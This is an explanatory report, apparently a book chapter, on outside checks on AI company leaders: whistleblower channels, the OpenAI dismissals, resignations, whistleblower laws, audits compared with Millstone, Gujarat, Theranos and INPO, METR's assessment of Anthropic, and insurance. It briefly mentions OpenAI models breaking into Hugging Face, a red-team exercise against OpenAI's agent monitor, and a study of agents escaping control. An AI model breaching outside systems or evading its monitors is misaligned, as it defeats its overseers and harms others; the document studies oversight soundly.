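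### Outside oversight at Millstone

The Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut had a programme for employees' safety concerns, but it did not work. Its operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had commissioned repeated reviews since 1991. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996), these reviews found that managers left known problems unsolved and "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns". The company did not carry out the reviews' recommendations in a coordinated way. Its own study team blamed a lack of support from senior executives and noted that managers were generally unable to admit mistakes.

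Employees at Millstone therefore went to the regulator, which received an average of 42 allegations a year. One engineer's complaint about how the plant moved spent fuel reached the cover of *Time* magazine in March 1996. The regulator was also part of the problem, and it set up a review of how it had handled ten years of complaints from the plant.

In October 1996, the commission ordered the company to fix its treatment of employees before it restarted any of the three reactors. The company had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the regulator, to oversee this work. Nobody in that organisation could have previously worked on the activities it would oversee. The overseer had free access to the site and could investigate complaints of harassment and survey the staff. It sent its findings to the company and the regulator at the same time, so managers could not soften a report before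 the regulator saw it. The company had to respond to every recommendation.

An employee could also take a concern to the overseer. The overseer would first encourage her to tell the company, and then the regulator. If she would do neither, the overseer had to pass the concern to the regulator and limit who learned her name.

Little Harbor Consultants got the job. Its contract barred it from working for the company for 12 months after the oversight ended, so that it could not hope to win more work by writing favorable reports. By January 1999, the regulator's staff concluded that employees' concerns were getting thorough, unbiased investigations. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) cites good results in staff surveys and a substantial fall in allegations to the regulator over the previous four to five months, and recommends ending the oversight.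 In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (Diaz, 1999), one of the regulator's commissioners agreed that the improvement had lasted for seven months with little help from the consultants.

A fall in allegations could also mean that people had become more afraid. That is less likely at Millstone, because the surveys and the consultants' observations also suggested improvement. It is harder to tell which part of the order was responsible, because the company appointed a new head of its nuclear business in 1996, at the same time as outside oversight was introduced.

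Even with the consultants overseeing the company, a case of possible retaliation arose in the summer of 1997 against employees in a programme that dealt with motor-operated valves. Travers considered the company's response effective, but the regulator's enforcement action was still pending a year and a half later. The consultants also lost the safeguard on their independence at the end. The company wanted to keep hiring them for periodic assessments, which meant changing the contract, and the regulator's staff did not object because local people trusted the consultants. That trust was a good reason to keep them, but the next outside overseer might write its reports with future work in mind.

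Millstone's design is the most useful of the three for a company whose leaders punish dissent, because it relied on a regulator that could keep the reactors shut rather than on the leaders' goodwill. An AI regulator would need a similar power, such as withholding permission to release a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it could in principle impose similar terms from inside the company.

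### The dismissals at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and that Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three about a month after METR published its report in late August.

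OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety and denied that the company had retaliated: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reports by TechCrunch and CNBC.

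The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They denied misconduct, and denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, which had reported that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. Each also gave a separate account:

- **Korbak** said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
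- **Wang** said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

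Both sides could be sincere. OpenAI has good reason to guard details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. The researchers wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so a person could follow the team's usual practice and still break a written rule.

All three had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing the race, which makes the timing look suspicious. Judging whether it is would require knowing how OpenAI treats employees who mishandle information but have not spoken out, and those who speak out but have broken no rules. If it dismisses the first group and keeps the second, its explanation is credible. Nobody outside the company has those records, and no independent party had publicly reviewed the evidence by mid-October.

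There is also no public evidence that an executive's pride or ambition played a part. Any company with valuable secrets has a market incentive to punish leaks.

The dismissals could have the chilling effect the researchers warned about even if dissent had nothing to do with them, because other employees have to guess at the company's reasons. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million that she would lose if OpenAI fired her. If she thinks raising an objection carries a 1% chance of being fired, her expected loss from objecting is $20,000. If the dismissals lead her to put the chance at 10%, her expected loss rises to $200,000.

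OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing its secrets. At Millstone, an outsider investigated complaints of retaliation and reported to the regulator. An independent lawyer with access to OpenAI's files could tell the staff whether the three dismissed employees had broken a clear rule and whether the company had punished others for the same thing. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' requests to keep models monitorable, place outside safety auditors inside the company and support open discussion, and a review of the dismissals would be an easy way to show that it does.

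*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, covers similar disputes at OpenAI in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher fired that spring, linked his dismissal to a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason. Former employees also revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and could cancel their shares if they refused. The company dropped those terms after a public outcry. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a "right to warn", including an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

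### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. In a post on X, he warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action. Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing in October, alongside representatives of the companies he had accused of "gambling with our lives".

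David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and explained in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works for such capable systems. He praised his colleagues but thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed as it hurried from one launch to the next. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

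OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it shelved the launch of a version of Astra that had failed the company's safety tests. Internal checks therefore stopped at least one release while Robinson was arguing that the company lacked care. He might answer that a company with enough backup would not rely on a last-stage test.

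A dissent channel suits an objection to one decision, but Coxon objected to the race itself, which no safety committee could have settled. Resigning lets a person address lawmakers and the public without anyone's permission. Giving up money makes the warning more credible, because someone who only wanted attention would find a way to get it without that loss. It shows that the person is sincere, but the prediction could still be wrong. One senior Democrat in Congress said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

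When a worried employee resigns, the company loses a critic. If three people on a safety team of ten are very worried and two of them resign, the worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%, and the next launch decision involves fewer objections. Someone who leaves also stops seeing new test results, so their warning goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from giving details. Hubinger and Marks, two of the Anthropic employees who echoed Coxon, spoke up and kept their access. A company that tolerates this gets some of the benefit of a resignation without losing the person.

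Neither Coxon nor Robinson accused a particular executive of vanity. They complained about haste and a race between companies. Market incentives could explain both as well as personal motives could. The political effect was limited at first. Solender reports that Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent, and that many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won control of Congress.

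### Legal protection

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law, so they do little for an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous decision. Newer rules try to fill this gap for AI:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Proposed US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover the AI Act from August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
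| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a serious danger |
| To whom | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Federal regulators, Congress or the company |

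California's law comes closest to requiring a real dissent channel. A frontier AI company with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not send it to that person. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, this rule could lead a company to disclose reasons it would rather keep private.

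The law has large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed such a danger might not count as a covered employee. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list of people employees can report to, so the law does not clearly protect a researcher who talks to METR. A quarterly report to the board could also arrive long after a launch.

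The European Union's general whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employee can also go straight to the authorities, and can go public if they fail to act or if the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But the directive protects people only when they report a suspected breach of the rules, and the AI Act exempts much of the research companies do before putting a system on the market. Many people who work on frontier models are in the United States, where European remedies would be harder to use.

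US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no law forbids the company's conduct. It would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. By September 2026, its chances of passing that year looked poor. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker had shown no interest in a broad AI law.

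The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. At a listed AI company, that could cover someone who shows that the company misled investors about a safety problem, but not someone who thinks a risk it honestly disclosed was too large to take.

New York City's council has considered a proposal by its speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers part of any fines the city recovers from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The health care frauds suggest that such rewards work, but Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research in which very large rewards reduced whistleblowing because employees no longer received the information they needed to report a problem. An AI company that feared being reported by its own testers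 might show each of them only a small part of the results, leaving nobody on the safety team with enough information to object.

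## Outside audits and inspections

An employee who objects to a release may have seen only part of the evidence, and her job depends on the people she is criticising. An outside auditor avoids both problems if she has full access and is paid by someone other than the company. She also has no earlier claims to defend, unlike an executive who has told investors that the model is safe.

An audit can correct an overconfident leader's estimate of the danger, but only if she gives it enough weight, and powerful people tend to discount advice. An audit is therefore more reliable if the results also go to someone who can stop the release, such as a board or a regulator. An ambitious leader already knows the danger, so an audit would restrain her only if the results went to someone with that power.

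A leader can spoil an audit by choosing the auditor, paying them or limiting what they see. Suppose each auditor independently has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. A leader who can hire up to three and publish only the most favorable report has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of finding one who misses it. An auditor who wants more work from the same company also has a reason to be lenient. A leader can also refuse an inspection altogether, as OceanGate did when it declined to have its submersible Titan classified.

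### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

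*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, they changed four things:

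- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not reward a favourable report.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that only 41% did. Even if every plant within the limit passed its audit, 52 of every 93 passes went to plants over it. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best, so the regulator learned almost nothing from it.

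The new system made a large difference across all the pollutants:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. This makes it unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest people.

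Plants in the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where plant operators expected a penalty for a bad one.

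Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

An AI auditor's work is harder to check, because nobody can remeasure the chance of a rare disaster the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later. A second team could still repeat specific tests, for example of whether a model's safeguards resist a determined attacker. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but very few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model.

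### The inspection of Theranos

Theranos, a company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in California in 2003, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and James Mattis, who later became secretary of defence. Very few directors had experience of blood testing. Holmes also controlled the votes, so the directors could not have removed her.

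In September 2015, after former employee Erika Cheung complained, the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories sent inspectors to Theranos's lab. They compared the lab's quality records with the results it had sent to patients and found that it had kept reporting the results of a clotting test even though its quality checks were failing. Doctors use this test to set doses of a blood thinner, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or severe bleeding. In January 2016, the agency told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own testing machine, and the agency revoked the lab's licence.

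The inspectors knew how a laboratory should work, had a legal right to see the records and didn't rely on Holmes for information. But such inspections can also fail. According to former employees, an inspector who visited in 2013 saw only the part of the lab that used conventional machines, and the company told staff not to enter or leave the other part during the visit. In 2015, the inspectors had Cheung's complaint to guide them. A dissent channel and an outside inspection can therefore make each other more effective.

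In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. She testified that she had believed in the technology, and denies that she meant to deceive anyone. The inspectors did not have to decide whether she was dishonest or overconfident, because the failed quality checks were dangerous either way. Audits of AI companies have the same advantage, since outsiders can seldom establish a leader's motives.

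### How nuclear plants compete to be safe

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American companies that ran nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant in the country about every two years. The inspection teams include experts on loan from other companies. INPO rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and does not publish the ratings.

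The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows each company's ratings to other chief executives in the industry. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president displayed the latest ratings, company by company, to the industry's leaders. A chief executive with a poor rating lost face in front of the people whose opinion probably mattered most to him.

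This gives leaders who compete for status a reason to favour safety. In the earlier game between two leaders who wanted to come first, each did 0.3 better by rushing, whatever the other did. If a leader who rushed also lost more than 0.3 in standing among other chief executives, both would choose the careful schedule without having to become less competitive.

The industry's record improved greatly. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO was only partly responsible, because regulation became stricter and operators gained experience over the same period. Both INPO and government inspectors also missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers at the plant discovered it in 2002.

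Peer pressure from INPO also needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not make adequate changes. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's president and chief executive both left in 1988.

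Rees's title refers to another condition. After Three Mile Island, the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. AI companies meet INPO's conditions only in part:

| What helped INPO | Nuclear companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fear of one accident | Strong after 1979 | Present, but no accident on that scale yet |
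| A regulator that can stop work | Could shut any plant | Some power in Europe, and no licensing of models in the United States |
| Little competition | Most had a regional monopoly | Intense competition |
| Comparable safety records | Similar machines and common measures | No agreed measure of safety |

The AI industry probably resembles the nuclear industry most in the shared fear that one company's accident would hurt the others. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry. The biggest difference is competition. A nuclear company could explain a near miss to the others without losing customers, but an AI company that did so might help a rival sell its own model or build a better one.

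A limited form of outside audit might still work even if companies kept their technical secrets. An independent body could rate how well each company investigates incidents and whether it keeps its own safety promises, then show the ratings to all the chief executives together. This might influence them because they already watch each other closely. But the ratings would do little to restrain an executive who despised the others, and might even please him if he thought they were all too timid.

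### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine more than finished models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop them faster than it can adapt its safeguards, or than outsiders can follow.

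METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked to use those models nor was given the chance. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

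Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate from test scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

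METR also criticised how Anthropic had described AI's acceleration of its research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but said the pace had less than doubled. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

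The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra also quotes an early November filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

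METR's findings don't show that an executive's optimism or ambition influenced the August wording. The company was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a market incentive to avoid announcing that it had crossed a danger line, and its staff may have believed that the true figure was below 2. But a leader's bias could decide a call this close, and it took an outsider with access to the private report to point this one out.

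METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One problem was that the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### What Anthropic could hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

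Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to build models faster could intensify the race. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers have no way to tell the difference. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, which is much better than cutting text without saying so. It did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and it said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

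Someone bound to secrecy could read the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. At the Millstone nuclear plant, the outside overseer sent its findings to the regulator and the company at the same time. That arrangement would let the government see technical secrets while keeping them from Anthropic's rivals.

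A company can compromise an audit by paying the auditor, choosing the auditor or limiting what it examines. Payment was the smallest problem here, because Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no money, and METR had recently raised commitments of about $71 million. But Anthropic chose METR and could limit the audit. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. The check would have come close to measuring a safety decision, because computing power is one of the main resources a leader can give to safety work or withhold from it.

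METR also depends on AI companies in less obvious ways, which give it a reason for restraint even without a fee. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them, there are too few staff for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. But METR's dependence did not stop it from telling the public twice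 that Anthropic's reports on automated research had significant faults. Outsiders cannot know whether that dependence led METR to soften anything it said.

The terms have since improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier arrangement in which Anthropic could veto publication or cut any part of the review, although it cut nothing. In October, the company gave six METR employees laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that under the new terms Anthropic can't block publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

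Anthropic compares this to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those inspectors work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could supply some of the missing authority, since it appoints most of the board. The trust had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

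### OpenAI's arrangements, and what the law requires

OpenAI has given outsiders access for particular projects. METR evaluated its GPT-5.6 Sol model before release in June 2026. In an exercise published in October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also conducted an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI later dismissed METR's main contact at the company in a dispute over how he had communicated with METR.

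Such projects can also cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. Comparing companies like this is a first step towards ratings like INPO's.

Two main proposals would make audits routine. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues had set out a more general scheme that January in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It defines four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive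 its auditors. Publishing an audit's level would let readers judge how much weight to give it.

Neither proposal removes the conflict of interest if companies still choose their own auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but the Gujarat auditors had a conflict of interest without owning the plants, because they wanted to be hired again. The equivalent of the Gujarat reform would be a fund that all the companies pay into, run by a body that assigns the evaluators and has a second team repeat some of their tests.

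The law so far requires less than that. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to choose independent outsiders to evaluate these models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand access to a model, appoint its own experts to examine it, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. If the office uses these powers, it could back up the evaluators that companies choose in Europe, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO.

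METR lists California, New York and Illinois as US states with laws covering frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it does not require an audit, so a leader who sees no need for outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that the company used none.

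### Insurers as a check on founders

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a financial reason to estimate it accurately. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers could act as private regulators of frontier AI. They can charge more for riskier conduct, inspect companies, require safeguards, or refuse coverage. Trout expects this to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where market pressure is weak and overconfidence is strongest.

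With the figures from the decision rule, a disaster costs 50 and has a 4% chance of happening, so an insurer would charge at least 2 to cover it in full. The premium is based on the insurer's estimate of the risk, so even a leader who thinks the chance is 1.5% would hold the model back, since the company gains only 1 from the release.

But she would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because she thinks the cover is worth only 0.75 and the insurer charges 2. The leaders who most need correcting will therefore find the price absurd, which is a strong argument for making the insurance compulsory. Even compulsory insurance would not stop the ambitious leader, whose total gain of 2.5 exceeds the premium.

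Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. As a remedy, he proposes a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, designed to encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably one that the AI companies own jointly. A company could not use an insurer that it owns by itself, since its leader would then be judging the risk again.

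A joint insurer would have some of INPO's advantages, because each company would lose money if another were reckless. The nuclear companies' joint insurer for damage to their plants already requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

The size of the possible losses is the main limit on insurance. If the insurer covers only the first 5 of a loss of 50, the premium falls to 0.2. The overconfident leader puts the expected cost of the remaining 45 at 0.675. Her total of 0.875 is less than the gain of 1, so she releases the model. In this example, insurance changes her decision only if it covers more than 10.

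American nuclear companies jointly cover damage to the public up to about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. An AI insurer with the same limit would lose $16 billion whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $1 trillion, so its premiums would give companies no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.
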